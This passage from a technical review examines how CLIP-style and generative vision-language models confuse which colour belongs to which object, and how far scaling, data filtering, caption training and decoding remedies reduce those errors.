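These experiments tested whether CLIP recognises an object, not whether it assigns the object the right colour. Strong associations helped here because the second object was a useful clue to the first. In the two-fruit test they lead to errors because the clue comes from the wrong fruit. Comparing the PMI of each fruit-colour pair with CLIP's swapped answers would connect the two findings, but Qu and Xie did not test colours.

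Captions are also an imperfect record of what pictures show, because people tend not to mention what seems obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) attributes some of the reasoning failures of vision-language models to this tendency, called reporting bias. If few people write that a lemon is yellow, the PMI of "lemon" and "yellow" in captions will understate how often the two appear together in the images.

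### Can a generative model inherit CLIP's associations?

Qu and Xie also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIP encoder pretrained on LAION-400M, and tested it on VQAv2 and on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image. For each question, they averaged the PMI over all pairs of words in the question and its correct answer. For "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman", the words were "wear", "glasses" and "woman".

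| Questions | Correlation with accuracy | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 0.70 | 15 points |
| VQAv2, open-ended | 0.62 | 15 points |
| VQAv2, yes or no | 0.80 | 4 points |

The correlations for open-ended questions are weaker than for CLIP alone, but the gaps are about as large, so next-word training on top of CLIP evidently doesn't remove the dependence on familiar combinations. This suggests that a captioning model can inherit associations from a contrastively trained image encoder. BLIP-2's encoder was also trained contrastively, which may explain some of its swapped colours.

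However, the experiment doesn't prove that the associations came through the encoder. Qu and Xie calculated PMI from the words of the question and answer, not from the picture. LLaVA's language model had learned from text in which many of the same words occur together, so it could favour familiar answers even without CLIP's influence. Questions with unusual combinations of words may also be harder for other reasons.

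The standard LLaVA-1.5, which uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder, gave correlations of 0.76 on TextVQA and 0.73 on VQAv2, even though the PMI values still came from LAION-400M. Qu and Xie suggest that different web datasets contain similar combinations of concepts. The language model is an equally good explanation, since both versions used the same one. Running the same questions without images would show how much of the correlation comes from language alone.

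LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" for things that often occur together, which would resemble the false "yes" answers about absent objects. But they used only questions whose correct answer was "yes", and better recognition of familiar combinations would produce the same pattern there. Distinguishing the two explanations also requires questions whose correct answer is "no".

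### Weaker associations and weaker bias

Yamada and colleagues found that weaker associations go with less bias by testing the eight kinds of object in their experiment on characteristic parts. They took the strength of each association from ConceptNet, a database of related words. For each object they chose five words, from the most to the least strongly related. The words for "cat" were "feline", "animal", "pet", "kitten" and "dog".

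Each kind of object had a ranked list of words. CLIP had to complete phrases such as "cat …" with one of eight words, one from each list and all at the same rank. Bias declined noisily from the strongest words to the weakest.

The trend supports the bag-of-concepts explanation, but the test has two weaknesses. First, ConceptNet's ranking is not based on CLIP's training data, and some of its choices are odd, such as ranking "pistol" fifth for "gun", after "shooting". Second, weakly related words may not describe either object in the picture well. That would make CLIP's answers more random and bring the correct and swapped rates closer together, even if its bias still worked the same way.

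### Do larger models make fewer of these errors?

Yamada and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP with image encoders of very different sizes. The CAB scores ranged from 0.860 to 0.961, and larger encoders did not clearly reduce the bias. The version used in the main experiments tied for the highest score, so those experiments somewhat overstate the bias of CLIP models in general. But even the best version chose the right colour only 12.1% of the time and the other fruit's colour 84.2% of the time.

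Size made little difference to Qu and Xie's results either. Among four CLIP models all trained on LAION-400M, the accuracy gap on generated pictures fell from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest. In LLaVA, replacing the smallest encoder with the largest reduced the gap on open-ended VQAv2 questions from 15.8 to 14.0 points.

A much larger comparison comes from Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters on three tasks:

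- ImageNet measures ordinary recognition.
- CelebA asks whether a celebrity's hair is blonde. Gender is a misleading cue because few of the blonde people are men.
- UrbanCars asks whether a car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can point to the wrong answer.

For the last two, the researchers split the pictures into groups, such as country cars on a city street beside a traffic light, and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group. The table shows how closely the models' ranking by size or data matched their ranking by performance.

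| Factor | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The link between model size and performance therefore weakens as the number of misleading cues rises. The same happened within UrbanCars, where the correlation with size was 0.52 for pictures in which both cues agreed with the car, but 0.16 when both contradicted it. The correlation with the amount of data was almost the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models mainly get better at using context, which helps only when the context is typical.

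They also compared models that differed only in size, and reported that worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average for the larger model. This is weak evidence that increasing size reduces accuracy. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 26 comparisons and fell in 13, and many of the comparisons reuse the same models. The average is negative only because of the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, where accuracy fell by an average of 14.9 points across nine comparisons. In the other 17, it rose by an average of 1.5 points.

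The scores also vary in ways that model size doesn't explain. For four CLIP models trained on the same two billion pairs, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. One possible reason is that the task has only two answers, so a model with a slight bias toward the word "sedan" over "pickup" will do badly on a whole class of cars, whatever the background. When Sarridis and colleagues used a set of 80 differently worded prompts, the correlation with size on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which was still much lower than on ImageNet.

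### More data or different data?

The amount of training data predicted performance on UrbanCars better than model size did, and Sarridis and colleagues argue that careful data selection also matters. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7% on their worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a slightly larger unfiltered collection. The researchers attribute the whole gap to filtering, but DFNDR-2B comes from the developers of MobileCLIP2, a model family with its own design and training method, which may also contribute to the gap.

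Other rows of their results show no such benefit. DataComp-1B is a filtered selection from the same source as the unfiltered CommonPool-1B, yet models trained on each averaged 62.0%. On CelebA, models trained on the filtered data did much better, averaging 81.1% against 52.7%. These averages also cover different mixtures of models, so we can't tell from them how much filtering helps.

More data doesn't necessarily weaken an association. If a collection grows tenfold but keeps the same proportions, every PMI stays the same. The model sees ten times as many examples of rare combinations, which may explain why larger collections coincided with better results on unusual pictures, but it also sees ten times as many common ones. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), increasing the data for a SigLIP model from 10 to 100 billion examples did not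 reduce its association between gender and occupation.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tried to separate the effect of the data's source from the effects of its amount and of model size. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, all with the same contrastive loss. The models matched photographs of people with words related to crime, warmth or competence. The researchers measured bias as skew, which is how much more often a model gave a label to one group than to another. If a model linked 12% of one group and 8% of another to crime, the skew would be 0.5, because the first rate is 50% higher than the second.

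On one set of portraits, enlarging the model reduced the gender skew for crime from 1.19 to 0.23 in CLIP, but increased it from 0.45 to 2.18 in OpenCLIP trained on the same number of pairs. A second set of photographs showed the same pattern. Both models used the same loss, so the difference probably comes from the data, although other training details could also contribute.

It is less clear which data source is fairer. The abstract says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION reduces gender bias and increases racial bias, but the table of results shows roughly the reverse. When model size and amount of data were equal and the three kinds of label were averaged, OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION, had more gender skew in three of four comparisons and less racial skew in three of four. The study included only one model for each combination of size and data, and its skew measure is unstable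 for rare labels such as crime, which the models gave to between 3% and 13% of the images.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a broader study, points in the same direction on the main question. It examined 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of training data predicted their social bias. However, associations between groups of people and traits may not behave like those between fruit and colours. A model can link women with certain jobs and still assign colours to the right objects.

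### Experiments that change the data

Most of this evidence is correlational because researchers compared finished models, or pictures with more and less familiar combinations of concepts, without changing the training data. A few studies control the combinations more directly.

Uselis and colleagues trained small transformer models from scratch and found that the models could bind concepts in new combinations once the training data covered enough of the possible combinations. The variety of the data therefore matters as well as its amount. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) argue in *CLIP Won't Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why* that ordinary image-text data lacks the properties CLIP needs to learn binding. Training on longer captions is one attempt to supply those properties.

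Familiar combinations can also make a model look better at binding than it is. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* tested nine versions of CLIP on artificial pictures, and accuracy fell steadily as more of the combinations were new to the model. It also checked ARO's attribute items against COCO, a common source of fine-tuning data. Combinations from the correct captions appeared in COCO 79.8% of the time, and those from the swapped captions 41.8%. A model fine-tuned on COCO could therefore pick many correct captions because they are familiar, which may explain part of the gain Yuksekgonul and colleagues achieved on these items.

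All these experiments used contrastive models or similar ones, so they can't show whether captioning models depend less on familiar combinations than contrastive models trained on the same data. Few studies vary the data and the objective together.

The results of Sarridis and colleagues do allow one rough comparison of objectives. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 both learned from Google's WebLI collection of ten billion pairs, but SigLIP 2 added a captioning loss, along with other changes. The table gives their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars at matching encoder sizes and image resolutions:

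| Encoder and image width | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 256 pixels | 61.6% | 82.4% |
| Base, 384 pixels | 67.2% | 78.4% |
| Large, 256 pixels | 36.8% | 34.4% |
| Large, 384 pixels | 56.8% | 38.4% |

SigLIP 2 did better with the smaller encoder and worse with the larger one. On CelebA, the two families never differed by more than 1.2 points. Adding a captioning loss therefore did not consistently protect against misleading cues, at least when the trained model still produced its answers by comparing an image vector with a text vector.

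## What reduces these errors?

A remedy for the purple lemon error can teach a model either to find the lemon's own colour in the image or to assume that lemons are yellow. Only a test with objects in unusual colours can show which one the model learned.

### Adding a transformer to CLIP

Yamada and colleagues tested whether processing image and text together would reduce the swaps. They put a transformer on top of CLIP's two encoders and trained it on VQA-v2 to choose among 3,129 common answers.

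This lowered the CAB score on fruit in natural colours from 0.961 to 0.371 when CLIP stayed frozen, and to 0.420 when CLIP's encoders were trained too. The frozen version gave the right colour 35.2% of the time, up from 1.1%, and the other fruit's colour 9.4% of the time, down from 93.2%.

The team also built three versions that used text features from the language model BERT instead of CLIP's text encoder. Across all five versions, lower CAB scores correlated with higher accuracy on VQA-v2. This doesn't show that better binding raised the accuracy, because most photographs show things in their usual colours, and a model that learns those colours will improve on both measures.

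The results for unnatural colours are much less favourable:

| Model | Correct | Other object's colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 43.6% | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| CLIP frozen, with transformer | 21.6% | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| CLIP trained too, with transformer | 21.6% | 13.2% | 65.2% |
| BERT text features, image encoder trained | 30.8% | 16.5% | 52.7% |
| BERT text features, image encoder frozen | 31.3% | 15.3% | 53.4% |
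| BERT text features, large-scale joint pretraining first | 57.4% | 10.5% | 32.1% |

Four of the five versions were right less often than CLIP alone. Yamada and colleagues attribute this to the typical colours those versions had learned. If the models could choose any of the 3,129 answers, some answers that named neither colour may instead be near misses, such as "pink" for red.

The same numbers are also some evidence of better binding. When the frozen version named one of the two colours in the picture, it chose the right one 74% of the time, compared with 46% for CLIP alone. A model that couldn't bind at all should score about 50%. The transformer therefore seems to have learned some binding while becoming much worse at reporting unexpected colours.

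Only the last version improved in both respects. Its extra training data may have helped because of its size, its variety or its many questions about particular objects, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Training with altered captions

Adding a transformer means image and text vectors can no longer be computed separately and reused, which is CLIP's main practical advantage. Other remedies keep the dual encoder and change its training. The best known is NegCLIP, the version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO with swapped captions and similar images.

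Later models extended this idea. CE-CLIP uses a language model to replace words in captions, DAC trains on longer machine-written captions and altered versions of them, and TripletCLIP adds generated pictures that match the altered captions. *No Hard Negatives Required* tested all four models on SugarCrepe and on SugarCrepe++, which gives each picture two correct captions in different words. A model passes a SugarCrepe++ example only if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one, which would happen a third of the time with random scores.

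| Model | SugarCrepe, swapped (chance 50%) | SugarCrepe++, swapped (chance 33%) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.7% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 75.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| CE-CLIP | 74.9% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| DAC | 74.6% | 32.2% | 51.1% |
| TripletCLIP | 69.9% | 41.4% | 45.9% |

All four models beat CLIP when choosing between one correct caption and one wrong one. When a second correct caption is added, only NegCLIP still beats CLIP, and CE-CLIP and DAC fall to about chance. A model that had learned which attribute belongs to which object should accept a paraphrase as correct. These models may instead have learned what altered captions usually look like, which would replace one misleading association with another.

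*Long Story Short* (Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) found the same problem on other tests. DAC recognised the original word order of Flickr30k captions 95.7% of the time on ARO, but averaged 44.0% on SugarCrepe++, where CLIP averaged 53.3%. Among the nine models it compared, those with higher ARO scores tended to have slightly lower SugarCrepe++ scores.

NegCLIP's improvement is more convincing, though exposure to COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's material, may again explain part of it. The size of the drop in ordinary recognition is also uncertain. *No Hard Negatives Required* reports a 7.6-point drop on ImageNet, while Salazar and colleagues measured only 2.1 points.

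### Short phrases or longer captions?

*No Hard Negatives Required* proposes C²LIP, a method that does not use altered captions. It is based on the idea that a model may be able to match a long caption to its picture by treating the caption as a list of words, but not a short phrase such as "a red couch", because another picture in the batch may well contain a couch and something red.

The method fine-tunes SigLIP, a contrastive model, and adds two losses:

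1. Standard language software extracts the noun phrases from each caption.
2. One loss matches each phrase with the vector for the whole image.
3. The other uses the phrase to weight the image patches, then matches the phrase with the resulting mixture. The phrase "a red couch" should learn to draw mostly on the patches that show the couch.

The weighting adds no parameters and takes place only in training, so the finished model is still an ordinary dual encoder.

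The researchers also fine-tuned SigLIP on the same captions without the new losses, which makes this a better-controlled test than most. On SugarCrepe's swapped attributes, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 71.5% to 74.2%. The phrase loss raised it to 78.5%, and the patch loss added only 0.3 points. On all swapped items in SugarCrepe++, the full method scored 55.2%, compared with 49.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.9% to 73.5%, a smaller drop than NegCLIP's in the same comparison.

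Little of this benefit carried over to a generative model. In the team's tests, LLaVA scored 77.0% on SugarCrepe's swaps with SigLIP's image encoder and 78.5% with C²LIP's. Even with SigLIP's encoder, LLaVA did better than C²LIP on its own (73.1%), although LLaVA's language prior may have helped.

Salazar and colleagues instead fine-tuned CLIP on longer captions, using its usual contrastive loss. Their training set had 1.2 million detailed, machine-written descriptions, most of them longer than the 77 tokens that CLIP can read. Accuracy on SugarCrepe++'s swapped attributes rose from 39.1% to 52.2%, not far below NegCLIP's 57.5% in their tests. ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Accuracy at recognising the original word order of COCO captions also fell, from 47.3% to 37.7%, so the model evidently didn't become more sensitive to sentence structure in general.

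Long captions weren't enough by themselves. LongCLIP was trained on the same descriptions, but its developers froze part of the text encoder's information about word positions, and it reached only 40.8% on swapped attributes. Training on about 15,000 descriptions that people wrote to distinguish similar pictures worked better than training on some much larger collections. This fits the view that binding helps a model during training only if the data contains pairs that are easy to confuse.

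Both methods supply more statements about which object has which attribute, so the two findings on caption length may not conflict. The evidence for short phrases is stronger because it includes a control. Salazar and colleagues did not train a comparable model on short captions of the same images, so their gain could come from the quality of the descriptions rather than their length.

### Matching words with parts of the image

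A linear change to CLIP's text vectors can recover much of the binding for simple shapes, and a question beside the image can make one vector more useful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ABE-CLIP*, leave the model's parameters alone and change only how it scores a caption:

1. They compare every word's vector with every image patch and average the five best matches for each word.
2. A language parser finds which attribute belongs to which object in the caption. For "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", the method shifts the vector for "cube" towards "red" and away from "yellow", then adds the original vector for "cube" to the one for "red".
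3. They repeat the comparison with the shifted vectors and combine the result with CLIP's usual similarity.

The next table shows how often each model ranked the true caption above one with swapped attributes. ABC-6K consists of COCO captions that mention two colours, each paired with a false version in which the colours are swapped.

| Model | ARO, attributes | SugarCrepe, attributes | ABC-6K |
|---|---|---|---|
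| CLIP | 61.9% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| CLIP with the new scoring | 67.1% | 64.9% | 66.3% |
| FG-CLIP | 64.7% | 71.0% | 72.3% |
| FG-CLIP with the new scoring | 84.5% | 82.0% | 85.5% |

Ordinary CLIP gained little because its patch vectors don't match individual words well. FG-CLIP had already been trained to match phrases with image regions and on altered captions. The method needs no further training, but most of its success depends on using a model already trained in this way.

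The parser also does the binding in the text, so the model only has to match words with places. Zhang and colleagues tuned the weight of CLIP's usual similarity on the test datasets, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new data.

Oddly, the scoring formula also adds the size of the change that the shifted vectors make to the match, whether they raise or lower it. If they lower it, the addition exactly cancels the loss, so the shifted vectors can raise a caption's score but never lower it.

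### Favouring words that the image makes more likely

Generative models need a different remedy when their language prior outweighs the picture. One approach runs the model twice for each word, with and without the image, and favours words that the image made more likely:

score(t) = log P(t | I, earlier words) + α · [ log P(t | I, earlier words) − log P(t | earlier words) ]

The part in brackets is the PMI of the word and the image. In an invented example, a model shown a green lemon in poor light gives "yellow" a probability of 0.5 and "green" 0.3. Without the image, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05. At α = 1, "green" outscores "yellow" by about 6.5 to 1, because the image made "green" six times as likely and "yellow" less likely.

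This is another form of the correction that Lin and colleagues applied to BLIP. Ranking words by the score is the same as ranking them by their probability divided by the prior raised to the power α/(1 + α). With α = 3, that power is 0.75, close to the values that worked best for BLIP on COCO and Flickr30k.

In *BTS*, Shin (2026) tested the method on POPE's questions about objects. On the adversarial questions, accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 83.6% to 84.5%. The method fixed 38 of the 2,400 answers and made 16 correct answers wrong. Across three models and three sets of questions, it never lowered accuracy, but the largest gain was 1.2 points.

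Even these small gains don't always mean fewer false associations. LLaVA-NeXT changed 69 answers, all from "no" to "yes". It found more of the objects that were present, but also reported more that were absent. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote long captions, the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 25.7% to 28.2%. Shin also trained LLaVA-1.5 to prefer correct answers over the ones it gave without the image, which lowered POPE accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points on two of the three sets.

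Instead of removing the image, related methods damage the input, for example by adding noise to the image, and subtract the predictions the model then makes. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* and found that they don't target absent objects. With the noisy image, the correction pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's false "yes" answers further towards "yes".

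The reported improvements have a simpler source. These methods exclude improbable words, which brings random sampling closer to greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable word. The next table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object:

| Decoding method | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% |
| Subtracting predictions from a noisy image | 57.2% |
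| Random numbers in place of that correction | 51.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

On POPE, adding the same constant to the "yes" score on every question improved accuracy more than any of the three methods. Bendre and colleagues did not test removing the image entirely. Shin's small gains were measured against greedy decoding, so this criticism does not apply to those gains. *CONCOR* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by comparing the scores of the true word and the hallucinated word at the same position, before the method excludes any words.

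Suppressing the prior also has a drawback: *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) points out that the language model's influence supplies useful knowledge too. The paper also finds that larger models can often override misleading expectations without help when the conflict with the image is simple.

Chung and Yu keep the PMI but combine it with the probabilities of a separate language model that has never seen images, which replaces the captioning model's prior with a better one. In one test, LLaVA wrote what was unusual about each of two pictures, and GPT-3 chose the odd one from the descriptions. Accuracy rose from 59% to 73%. For BLIP-2 on VQAv2, it hardly changed (53.5% to 53.6%). The method seems to help mainly where an answer requires knowledge, such as the fact that Einstein lived before smartphones.

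### Examples, hints and edited pictures

Worked examples in the prompt have done more for unusual colours. With 16 of them, Wang and colleagues measured these changes in the accuracy of Qwen3-VL models:

| Model size (parameters) | Animals in unusual colours | Animals in usual colours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | +0.3 points | +6.2 points |
| 8 billion | +6.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 32 billion | +15.3 points | −3.8 points |
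| 235 billion | +18.9 points | +2.3 points |

Only the two larger models became much better at reporting unexpected colours.

Other changes to the input have had mixed results. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduced the bias towards typical numbers in counting by giving hints, having models reason, breaking up the familiar scene, or amplifying the model's attention to the parts it should count. *Seeing What Is Actually There* showed models the original picture beside the altered one. That often raised accuracy, but some models gave the typical answer even more often.

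These remedies address the prior, not confusion between two objects. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to studying that confusion. It tests models on the colour of one object among several of the same kind, such as one person's shirt in a group. Two remedies were tried: cropping the picture, and first directing the model to the particular object. Their effects differed between models, and neither fully solved the problem. Cropping can also remove context the model needs to identify the person in the question.

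Training on edited pictures could in principle address both problems. *CF-VLM* (2025) uses an image generator to make minimally changed picture-text pairs and fine-tunes a model to tell them apart. If the training pictures showed enough lemons in unusual colours, a captioning model could no longer predict the colour from the word "lemon". Dai and colleagues' masked-object loss has a similar aim. But edited pictures can introduce shortcuts of their own, and TripletCLIP's weak results on SugarCrepe++ show that adding them doesn't guarantee better binding.

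### Which remedies were tested on unusual attributes?

| Remedy | Test with unusual attributes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer on CLIP, trained on VQA-v2 | Two fruits in unnatural colours | Correct answers fell from 43.6% to 21.6% with CLIP frozen |
| Similar transformer with large-scale joint pretraining | Two fruits in unnatural colours | 57.4% correct |
| NegCLIP, C²LIP, ABE-CLIP, longer captions | None; altered captions of ordinary photographs | Better on most swapped captions |
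| Comparing predictions with and without the image | None; questions about whether objects are present | Gains of at most 1.2 points; no improvement in captions |
| PMI with a separate language model | Odd scenes, judged from written explanations | 59% to 73% with LLaVA |
| Worked examples in the prompt | One animal in an unusual colour | Gains of 15 to 19 points in large models |

Tests that swap the colours in captions of ordinary photographs can't show whether a contrastive remedy improved binding or taught the model typical colours. If the picture shows a yellow banana on a blue plate, the wrong caption describes a blue banana, and a model that has learned that bananas are yellow can reject it without using the picture. Shirts and cars are better test objects because they have no usual colour, but the published averages combine both kinds of object.

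Koishigarina and colleagues' linear correction is an exception among the contrastive remedies because it also worked on combinations of colour and object that were absent from its training. Researchers could easily test NegCLIP, C²LIP and ABE-CLIP in a similar way, because pictures of two fruits in unnatural colours already exist. The worked examples for generative models would need the same test with two objects in the picture, since a picture of a single animal has no other object whose colour the model could confuse with the animal's.
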